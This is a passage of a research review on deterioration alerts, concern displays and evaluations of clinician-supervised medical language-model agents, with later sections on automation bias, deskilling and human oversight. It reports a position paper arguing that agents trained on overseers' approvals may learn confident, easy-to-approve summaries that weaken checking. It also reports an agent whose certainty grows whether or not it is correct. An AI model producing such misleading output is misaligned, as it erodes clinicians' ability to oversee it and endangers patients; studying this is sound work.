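The score is almost the same at 64.9 and 65.1, so it can't by itself explain a sudden drop in escalations. Crossing the threshold of 65 sets off a response that includes the message, the huddle, the checklist and whatever plan the nurse and doctor agree on. The estimate is for that whole response, and Gallo and colleagues did not try to work out which part mattered. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a protocol for the Stanford programme, likewise defines the intervention as a model, a way of delivering its predictions and a workflow for the team. A hospital that only put the score on a wall screen would have no reason to expect the same result.

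The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near 65. A huddle may do less for a patient with a score of 85, whose doctors are probably already worried. The method needs a threshold, so researchers can't use it to study a trend display without one.

Escalations can fall without patients being any less ill, because a nurse has less reason to call the rapid response team if the huddle has already brought a doctor to the bedside. The estimated effect on deaths is close to zero, which fits this explanation, but its interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit.

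Sorting patients by their highest score could also distort the results, because treatment can change that score. If a huddle leads to treatment that stops a patient's score at 67 when it would otherwise have reached 80, she is counted in the group just above the threshold, and her good outcome makes the gap at 65 look larger. Gallo and colleagues expect any such distortion to hide a benefit instead. They found no unusual cluster of patients at the threshold, so the problem is probably small in either direction.

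#### One score, three ways of delivering it

Eleven New Jersey hospitals sent alerts from a modified version of the same score to the phones of their rapid response teams. Nahass and colleagues linked this system to lower mortality in a non-randomised study. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that among patients who scored above 60, the share assessed by the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5% and mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, a senior author attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

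The score made no detectable difference as a silent icon, and patients seemed to do better where it alerted specific people. This suggests that alerting specific people may help, but the hospitals also differed in their patients, thresholds and study designs. Duke University Hospital, where nurses ignored most of the pop-ups from an older score, has also moved toward alerting specific people. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports that its newer system sends 8.7 notifications a day to the charge nurse of a patient response team.

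The New Jersey hospitals next plan to track how fast scores are rising, so that they can reach patients before the scores cross the red threshold. This would use the trend to trigger an alert rather than show it to staff and let them judge.

### What clinicians ask for

Interviews can help explain why staff use one display and ignore another, though the samples are small. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype deterioration displays to seven doctors and eight nurses with at least five years' experience, and redesigned the screens after the first seven interviews. Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed 15 less experienced clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania about a sepsis warning system that did not yet exist. Six were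 nurses, and nine were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who could order antibiotics.

Both groups wanted to see trends. One doctor in the prototype study, looking at a score that had risen from 1.8 to 3.0, said the upward arrow would get attention, while a high but falling score probably would not. Sorting patients this way is sensible for spotting new problems, but a doctor who always did so could neglect someone who was improving slightly and still very ill. In the sepsis study, a nurse wanted to know how new an abnormality was, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant complained of having to scroll to find earlier white cell counts. So some of the demand for trends is a demand for easier access to results already in the record.

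Clinicians disagreed about how far back a trend should go. One doctor wanted it to cover about 72 hours in intensive care and eight in an emergency department.

Clinicians also asked for context about the patient. One doctor gave the example of a heart rate of 84 in someone whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had dropped from 9 to 6 since the day before. The heart rate looks normal, but such a large loss of blood should have raised it, so the normal reading is a bad sign. Another doctor recalled a patient with a good oxygen reading who was sent home by someone who did not know the patient was receiving supplemental oxygen. A trend of the vital sign alone would not show either problem.

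One doctor also liked the idea of greying out laboratory results more than 18 or 24 hours old. This is a simple way to show that older results add uncertainty, and readers don't need statistics to understand it.

Many of the clinicians in the sepsis study wanted risk stated in plain words, such as an 80% chance of septic shock in the next 24 hours. They disagreed about what level of risk should prompt treatment, which matters if a display leaves the threshold to them. One doctor said a risk of death above 30% might be enough to start antibiotics.

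Butler and colleagues also tried comet-shaped graphs, in which a longer tail meant more readings, but these were unpopular. One participant explained that they were not used to such graphs. Hospitals can train people to read an unfamiliar display, but it takes effort.

### What clinicians distrust

The title of Butler and colleagues' paper comes from a doctor's warning about colour. Clinicians already know what the colours and bold type in their record system mean, and this doctor thought they would not switch to a second scheme under stress. Another doctor had heard of opaque models that led to inequitable care and would probably dismiss any score unless they knew what went into it. A third doubted that a score could take treatment into account. After giving fluid for low blood pressure, this doctor would recheck the pressure after 15 and 30 minutes and look at the patient's colour, but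 did not expect the score to reflect either.

Clinicians in the sepsis interviews repeatedly mentioned false alarms. One nurse did not want an alert when a patient's heart rate reached 120 on getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. One clinician responsible for ordering treatment admitted to dismissing sepsis pop-ups just to clear the screen. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024) reports a third set of interviews, with eight nurses and seven doctors. They, too, repeatedly brought up trends and the worry that care is becoming too dependent on protocols.

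### Lessons from installing CoMET

*Principles for Real-World Implementation of Bedside Predictive Analytics Monitoring* (2021) describes what happened when the CoMET team installed its display in 14 units of a university hospital and a regional hospital. The team held more than 100 meetings and teaching sessions. The paper's author owns stock in the company behind the technology, and most of the paper's examples are successes.

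The team met many of the same doubts. One clinician saw no need for the score because the vital signs and laboratory results were already available. Another did not know what to do about a patient's cardiovascular risk of 4. The display had initially required no response, but the team responded to these doubts by adding protocols with thresholds for action, which every unit adopted or adapted. On one ordinary ward, a specified rise in the score started the rapid response protocol. In one intensive care unit, the same rise led to treatments that doctors had already approved or to a page to the doctor on call.

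The team also relabelled the display's axes. In the earliest version, in 2015, the labels were specific events such as intubation, and staff were confused when a patient at high risk of intubation did not need it. The new labels were measures of instability, and clinicians liked the change. But instability is harder to check than intubation. If a patient's score rises and nothing happens, staff can always conclude that the patient was briefly unstable, so they have less chance to learn how often the display is wrong.

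The training has a similar problem. In follow-up sessions, clinicians brought cases of patients who had deteriorated, and the team helped them find the hours when the score had already been high. These cases are persuasive, but they exclude patients whose scores rose but who stayed well. A nurse who learned only from these cases would come to trust the display whether its positive predictive value was 50% or 5%.

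In one of the more convincing examples, a nurse was already worried by a change in a patient's breathing, although the vital signs had barely moved. The display showed that the patient's respiratory risk had risen over four hours to five times the usual level, which gave her more confidence to call the doctor. An X-ray then showed pneumonia. Nurses in the sepsis study also said that an older alert had helped them press for action on a patient's behalf. A display could therefore benefit patients without improving anyone's judgement, by making it easier for a nurse to challenge a doctor who isn't worried. It could also give the same support to a nurse who is mistaken.

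### Asking for trends and asking to be interrupted

The clinicians in the sepsis study agreed that alerts should be unobtrusive, and they disliked any notice that blocked their work until they responded. Yet one nurse's idea of a good alert would still interrupt, though less often. It would appear once, require a reason before it closed, and then not reappear for a while. The same nurse thought alerts would be more useful to doctors, who may never see the patient during a night shift.

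Staff who had worked with a passive display were less keen on it. In the Minnesota pilot, Willis and colleagues surveyed 14 nurses, and 79% said they would prefer a pop-up. All of them wanted the predictions somewhere else in the record. Only 25% agreed that the predictions were accurate, so at least some nurses wanted a more intrusive display of predictions they did not rate as accurate.

By contrast, the Dutch nurses, who had worked without alarms, told Leenen and colleagues that alarms added nothing, provided every nurse assessed the trends and reported them each shift. This opinion comes from two focus groups with nine nurses, which lasted 27 minutes in total. The 46 staff in the wider survey were less enthusiastic. Although 83% agreed that the monitoring was useful, only 35% felt they needed it and 26% thought it saved time.

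The difference probably has more to do with routine than with preference. The Dutch nurses had a set time to look at the trends and a place to record what they saw, while the charge nurses in Minnesota had to notice an icon during other work. Staff need a prompt to look at a passive display, and a schedule can provide one without an alarm. The groups also had different jobs, since one charge nurse was watching over 30 beds.

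Scheduled assessments don't alert staff when a patient collapses between them. Leenen and colleagues acknowledge that staff on a ward without alarms could detect a cardiac arrest too late, though they consider such sudden events extremely rare on general wards. A hospital could keep alarms for sudden collapse and use scheduled trend reviews for slower changes, but none of these studies compared that combination with alarms or trends alone.

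## Evaluations of language-model agents working under clinicians

A language-model agent could do part of the work of reviewing a patient's trends before a clinician looks at them. Researchers tested several similar medical agents in 2025 and 2026, but none of these evaluations showed clinicians an agent's rising concern. The agents gave clinicians a finished result, such as an urgency level or a draft note, and left the decision to them.

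| System | Task | What the clinician gets | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Sorts readings from home monitors by urgency | One of four urgency levels, with reasons | 500 past readings |
| Guardrailed AMIE | Interviews patients without advising them | A draft note and message to edit and approve | 60 scenarios with actors |
| AMIE | Interviews patients before a clinic visit | A transcript and summary, with possible diagnoses | 100 real patients |
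| AI Consult | Checks a clinician's notes during a visit | A green, yellow or red signal, with advice | Real visits, in two studies |
| Tiered Agentic Oversight | Passes a case up through tiers of agents | A request for human review of some cases | Safety benchmarks and a small clinician study |

### Sorting readings from patients' homes

Sentinel, the remote-monitoring agent in *From Days to Minutes*, handles blood pressures, oxygen saturations and weights that chronically ill patients measure at home. For each new reading, it looks up the patient's conditions, medications, recent care and past vital signs, then chooses what else to search, such as clinical notes or records of phone calls. It then assigns the reading one of four levels: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (contact within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or no action. It made about ten searches per reading,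 averaging 14.2 for readings it called emergencies and 8.7 for those it dismissed.

AnsibleHealth, the company that makes Sentinel, tested it on 500 past readings from 340 patients, so its output did not affect anyone's care. Six physicians and nurse practitioners rated the readings on the same scale, with three rating each one, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. That standard is unreliable because two clinicians rating the same reading agreed only 59.7% of the time. Sentinel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more often (62.1%). Of the 467 readings with a majority rating, Sentinel matched it on 69.4%, rated 105 (22.5%) as more serious, and rated 38 (8.1%) as less serious.

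The researchers also compared Sentinel with two simpler systems. One used fixed thresholds, and the other looked for departures from the patient's own values over the past 30 days. The table shows how many urgent or emergency readings each system caught and how many less serious readings it wrongly put in those two levels.

| System | Caught, of 104 | False alarms, of 363 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 |
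| Fixed thresholds | 102 | 148 |
| Patient's own baseline | 19 | 22 |

The personal baseline did badly because it treated chronically abnormal values as normal. Sentinel raised 96 fewer false alarms than the fixed thresholds but missed ten more readings that needed attention within a day. On these figures, Sentinel is better only if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. However, at most one of its 12 misses was an emergency, and the fixed thresholds raised three times as many false alarms, which might lead staff to stop responding to them.

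Sentinel classified 56 readings as emergencies, its highest level, and a majority of clinicians agreed on 23 of them. At that rate, a service with 1,000 readings a day would have to contact about 120 patients a day, each within the hour, around 70 of them for readings that clinicians considered less urgent.

The abstract reports that Sentinel outperformed every individual clinician at catching emergencies, and at catching urgent and emergency readings together. When the researchers judged each rater against two clinicians who agreed, Sentinel caught 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians caught 24 of 40. These counts include some readings more than once, since only 24 readings had a majority for "emergency". The claim about urgent and emergency readings together conflicts with the study's results, in which one nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 (95%) and Sentinel caught 90.9%. The clinicians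 also worked fast, with median times of 7 to 28 seconds a reading.

#### Were the extra escalations justified?

Two physicians re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they judged 11 of the escalations justified and 6 debatable, meaning that the majority had rated the reading too low but Sentinel may have gone too far. They did not uphold the majority's rating in any case. This is encouraging, but both physicians could read Sentinel's full reasoning as they decided, and its arguments for danger may have swayed them. Nobody re-examined the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated too low, so the review could only improve Sentinel's record.

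One of the 17 cases shows how an agent can use a trend. An 87-year-old woman taking diuretics weighed 72 kg the day after leaving hospital. Her usual range was about 67 to 69 kg, so she was probably retaining fluid. Most of the clinicians had rated the reading "not an issue". Sentinel rated it urgent, one of the re-examining physicians agreed, and the other called it an emergency.

The clinicians who dismissed that reading had an interactive chart of her last 30 days on the screen. Showing clinicians a trend evidently does not ensure that they act on it, at least when they spend a few seconds on each patient. Sentinel may have had an advantage because it stated what the trend meant. Two language models, one of them the model Sentinel runs on, sorted all 105 of its over-triaged readings by cause and attributed 20 to worsening over several days. Trends can also mislead an agent. In the cases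 where the re-examining physicians initially sided with the majority, Sentinel had treated a normal reading, such as a blood pressure of 121/75, as concerning because earlier readings had swung widely.

In these tests, Sentinel had no memory of its earlier ratings. It reread the patient's history each time, so it could detect that her weight was rising but not that its own level of concern had been rising for three days. A developer could plot the successive ratings, but some of the changes would be random. When the researchers ran Sentinel five times on the same 100 readings, 17 received different levels across runs.

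### A draft for the physician to approve

AMIE is Google's system for interviewing patients by text chat and suggesting possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a guardrailed version that takes the patient's history but gives no individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite it up to three times. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient.

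A physician reviews the case on a screen with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. She can review the case whenever she has time, and the patient gets no diagnosis until the physician decides. The system revises its list of possible diagnoses at every turn of the interview, but the physician sees only the final list.

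The researchers tested Guardrailed AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two groups of clinicians, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Guardrailed AMIE avoided individual advice in 90.0% of its consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the early-career physicians (71.7%). Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% and 53.3%. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to working under these restrictions.

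The results for the reviewing physicians are less reassuring. They sent guardrailed AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the reviewers' decisions favourably in only half of the scenarios, most often objecting that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately. By their ratings, the edits improved the diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in about 13.

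Part of the explanation may be that reviewers often shortened the notes, for example by deleting the system's reasons for its diagnoses. They also often added advice on when the patient needed more urgent care. Automation bias probably doesn't explain the high approval rate, because reviewers didn't know which notes came from a machine and approved the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' messages just as often. Physicians may still approve a tidy draft without checking it carefully enough, whoever wrote it.

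Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing than physicians in an earlier study had spent on full consultations by text. That saving may not apply to ordinary appointments, where people talk instead of typing.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. The patients chatted with it up to five days before the visit while a physician watched by screen share, ready to step in. This version did tell patients what might be wrong, so they could discuss it at the visit. Their clinicians received the transcript and a summary that listed the possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers held it back for evaluation.

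The watching physicians never had to stop a conversation. They spoke to the patient themselves three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct a date that AMIE got wrong.

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who came to their appointments. In 16 of those surveys, they said they had no chance to read AMIE's output, which research staff had to email to them, and this took time. In the other 44, clinicians rated the output helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. We can't tell whether those changes were improvements because the study had no comparison group without AMIE.

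AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%. These figures may be too high, because for 52 patients no test confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE was scored against the judgement of a clinician who might have read its list first. Physicians who compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which, rated them about equally overall but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

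#### Confidence that rises whether or not it is right

The study also recorded something close to a concern signal, though nobody saw it at the time. After each turn, AMIE stored its current diagnoses with a probability for each. Brodeur and colleagues later used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract these lists and grade them against the final diagnosis. AMIE itself ran on that model for the first half of the study. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether its final list was right or wrong.

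A clinician watching AMIE's uncertainty fall would have learned that the interview was progressing, but not whether AMIE was approaching the right diagnosis. This is a serious problem for any display of an agent's developing confidence. People may trust a smooth curve that settles on an answer more because it looks like the result of accumulating evidence. The finding needs to be replicated, since AMIE's list was wrong for only about ten patients and an interview about one complaint differs from hours of monitoring on a ward. Until then, designers should assume that an agent can become steadily more certain of a mistake.

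### A checker in the background

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, provide most primary care in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

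Green appears as a tick and requires no action. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can choose whether to open. Red, for serious concerns, appears as a pop-up that she must read and acknowledge before she continues, but she can then ignore its advice.

Penda's experience suggests that the timing of feedback matters as much as its colour. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, though, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so the advice had to come while she was still deciding.

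The boundaries between colours depend on examples in the model's instructions. The team made missing vital signs a red because many later decisions depend on them. Gaps in the patient's history produced too many reds in early testing, so the team relaxed the rule for those gaps. A red can therefore mean that the patient is in danger, that the treatment is wrong or that nobody recorded a temperature. It describes the notes at one step of one visit and doesn't take into account how worrying the patient's condition was an hour earlier.

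#### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. The effect was larger after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

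The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. That may be right, but clinicians could also have learned which omissions triggered a pop-up and filled in those fields. The error rates are open to the same doubt because the reviewers saw only what clinicians had written down, and a tool that improves the notes can make care look better than it is.

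#### A trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in the summer of 2026, reports a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics at random to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

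| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The trial did not establish a benefit. The raw failure rate was slightly lower with usual care, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Adjusting for clinic is sensible, but the change in the result's direction after adjustment is a reason for caution.

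The team had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the confidence interval just excludes a reduction that large. A reduction of a quarter remains possible but would be hard to detect, because about 98% of patients did well either way.

Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Neither study establishes that patients recovered more often, though individual patients may have benefited. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

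The trial also gives unusually direct evidence of how clinicians relied on the advice. A panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision to follow or not follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

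These clinicians had the final say and often rejected good advice, as the dermatologists did in the reliance experiment described earlier. The panel may have judged them too harshly, since a record may not mention that a patient couldn't pay for a test or had already tried the drug. Still, requiring clinicians to acknowledge a pop-up doesn't guarantee that they will act on its advice.

### When agents ask for a human

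The systems described so far put a clinician in charge of every case. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) instead has agents check each other and ask for a human only in some cases. The agents work in three tiers, in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalating the case. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, the case can go to the next tier, which may accept it or send it back with comments. A final agent then combines all the opinions.

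Kim and colleagues found that agents often stated high confidence when they requested human review. In most requests made at a confidence above 0.90, the agent had rated the case as high or critical risk.

This makes sense because the confidence refers to the agent's assessment of risk. An agent can be 95% confident that a patient is in serious danger, which is a good reason to call a doctor. A hospital that passed cases to clinicians only when confidence was low would not refer that patient. A display therefore needs to show risk and confidence separately. If a screen showed only "95%", a nurse could read it as a very high risk, a very reliable estimate or permission to leave the decision to the agent. Even the correct reading may mislead her if the stated confidence is poorly calibrated, as it often is in language models.

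On a medical triage benchmark, the tiered system scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. In the small clinician study, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The cases in that study were probably harder, since the initial 40% is well below the benchmark score. The study supports keeping clinicians involved, because their feedback corrected the system. However, it measured how much clinicians improved the agents' answers, while a concern display is meant to help agents improve clinicians' decisions.

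The system records how a case moved up the tiers. The agents in each tier discuss the same description of the patient, so when concern grows from one tier to the next, it is because another agent took a more serious view. A clinician could read the record as a history of growing concern, even though the patient may not have changed.

### Many patients at once

An agent on a ward would have to follow many patients over a whole shift, which few evaluations require. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through simulated emergency department shifts with twelve patients each. Patients arrived at different times, their vital signs kept changing, and they could deteriorate while they waited. The agents ordered tests and treatment with no clinician involved, and a language model scored their work from 1 to 5.

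The best standard agent scored 4.39 for diagnosis but only 2.94 for carrying out the critical actions and 3.34 for acting on time. It usually identified the problem but did not take every action the diagnosis called for. Yuan and colleagues raised the last two scores to 3.67 and 3.79 by adding a library of treatment guidance, separate agents for triage, diagnosis and treatment, and a set of instructions that another agent rewrote between shifts.

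These results give a practical reason to leave treatment with clinicians, since the agents were better at diagnosis than at follow-through. But one of the failures would also affect an agent that only displays its concern. As the queue grew, the standard agent turned to recent and easier cases, and severely ill patients waited longer. If a monitoring agent did the same, its signal would be most out of date for severely ill patients. A display could reduce that risk by showing when the agent last assessed each patient.

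### What developers and clinicians say about autonomy

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that current systems need continuous human oversight, and one described today's agents as "0% autonomous". Most interviewees were researchers or developers, and only a nurse practitioner and a medical student took part specifically as clinical users. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how researchers and developers see clinicians than of what ward staff want.

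Participants thought agents worked best on paperwork, such as clinical notes and insurance approvals, where mistakes are less dangerous. Agents also supported clinical decisions, provided a clinician approved the result. One participant described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cut the clinician's work from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still checks the settings before they take effect.

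They gave several reasons for closely restricting agents' autonomy. One had asked a system of several agents which clinical trials a patient could join, and it sometimes listed four and sometimes none. Another said clinicians want the same input to give the same output, which language models do not reliably do. A physician who also researches AI pointed out that developers can make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

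One participant, a research director in federal health IT, preferred the phrase "AI in the loop" to the usual "human in the loop", meaning that the AI monitors, summarises and brings information to people's attention, while people make all the decisions. A concern display would do something close to this, but it would still create work. Another participant expected clinicians to spend more of their time "chaperoning" AI systems and thought that checking output was already a bigger bottleneck than producing it. A curve for every patient on a ward would add to the checking, unless it helped staff decide whom they could safely leave until later.

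A professor of biomedical engineering complained that most agents ignore time, although the order in which findings appear can matter as much as the findings themselves. Another participant said the acceptable amount of error also depends on time. A clinic that will see the patient again next week can correct a mistake, while an emergency department often can't. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical performance and only 5% measured behaviour over longer periods.

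The same gap appears in proposals for future systems. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, imagine an agent that follows patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and needs regular blood tests. The agent would store each patient's results, look at the trend and search for explanations such as missed doses or a new medicine. It would need a clinician's consent before any change of dose. But it would send the clinician only an alert, and only after a result had left the acceptable range.

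## Keeping the decision with the clinician: research on oversight, law and liability

The clinician formally keeps the decision when an agent only displays its concern, without recommending or taking any action. In practice, she could still lose some of her authority if the display influences her before she has formed her own view, or if she expects to be blamed for disagreeing with it.

### Automating information and automating decisions

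The case for displays rests on a distinction engineers have long made between stages of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a ward, a bedside monitor gathers readings, a warning score analyses them, a system that sends a message to call the doctor chooses an action, and an automatic infusion pump carries one out. A hospital can automate one stage heavily and leave the next to its staff.

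A concern curve shown without instructions automates only the gathering and analysis of information. Subaharan and colleagues' ward agent goes further, because it uses cut-offs to label the concern score as heightened vigilance or escalation. A hospital that wanted staff to choose the action would have to leave those labels off the screen.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested whether this boundary matters in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they later defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They expected that the more a machine did, the better people would perform while it worked and the worse they would perform when it failed (the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder). For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by how much it automated, then correlated that ranking with people's performance,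 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Performance | All experiments | Experiments that went from analysis to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| After it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two measured performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin laboratory that later tested graded alarms. And because the −0.90 is a rank correlation, it measures how consistently performance fell as automation increased, not how far.

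Researchers also dispute whether the pattern holds for professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used non-student participants. They then tested licensed nuclear plant crews in a full simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports finding that the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and found no loss of performance after a failure.

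Wickens and colleagues reply that a plant valve failed in the simulator while the software guiding the crews kept working, so the experiment did not test failing automation. They accept that their own meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators and that the question remains open for complex workplaces. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that with less automation, people in a simulated air traffic task were faster to resolve conflicts the system had missed. By contrast, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people had a better grasp of the situation when the computer chose between the options.

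These results give a hospital some reason to keep its agent from choosing actions. But failure in the meta-analysis meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. A concern display is more likely to fail by showing a low, flat curve for a patient who is getting worse, which gives the nurse no prompt to take over. That fault lies in the analysis, the stage that seemed safer to automate.

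### How a display can steer a decision

People tend to stay close to the first estimate they see, a bias called anchoring. A doctor who opens a record and sees that an AI agent's concern has been rising for six hours may start looking for reasons to agree with it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns clinicians that a plausible suggestion can make them less likely to consider unusual diagnoses. They may also check an output less carefully when it matches what they already suspected.

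A low curve can also influence a clinician's decision. AHRQ describes automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it is usually right. If the curve has been low for fifty patients who stayed well, a nurse may check the fifty-first less carefully. Automation bias is most likely under time pressure and heavy workload, which is when a hospital would most want help from a display.

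Kolesnikov's coloured bar, which doubled the odds that participants would seek help, is the best evidence that information alone can change what people do. The bar automated only the analysis stage of the four-stage scheme, yet it influenced the choice of action. Most of the other evidence on automation bias in clinicians comes from systems that named a diagnosis or a treatment, so a curve may influence them less than that evidence suggests. Clinicians also resist advice, sometimes too much, as when the dermatologists and the Kenyan clinical officers rejected good suggestions.

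### Whether clinicians' skills fade

Unlike automation bias, which affects one decision at a time, a loss of skill would affect every later decision, including those made when the system is down. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Because the machine handles the routine cases, operators get little practice and are least prepared for the rare cases that still need them.

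The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors find polyps. They compared examinations done without the software before and after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

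Polyp software does much of the looking, but a nurse with a concern display still takes observations and sees the patient. The skill most at risk on a ward is probably working out from a chart that someone is deteriorating. AHRQ also describes the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produced it themselves. A nurse who reads that concern has been rising since 16:00 may remember less about the patient than one who noticed the faster breathing herself. Newly qualified nurses could be affected most, since they might never learn to read the chart well without the curve.

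### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this worry from using automation to supervising it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, so its supervisor starts approving them without reading closely. As she gets less practice at the underlying work, she becomes worse at spotting errors. If developers train the agent on her approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens her checking further.

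This is a position paper with no new data, and much of the evidence it describes comes from software development, essay writing and chatbot use. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and they also rely on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. But someone who delegates an essay isn't overseeing the model, so the evidence is stronger for the claim that using AI can weaken skills than for the claim that overseeing it does.

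Mitchell and colleagues argue that we can't assume people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user must authorise as the plan unfolds. This argument is weaker for a concern display, which requires no authorisation and can wait until the nurse has a moment. It would be strong again if the hospital let the agent page doctors unless somebody cancelled the call.

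They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because people rarely read explanations closely and heavy use wears down the attention needed to do so. They propose six groups of remedies instead. The ward examples below are untested illustrations.

| Remedy | Possible use with a concern display |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The nurse records her own level of worry before the curve appears |
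| Decision design | Staff review all the ward's curves together at set times |
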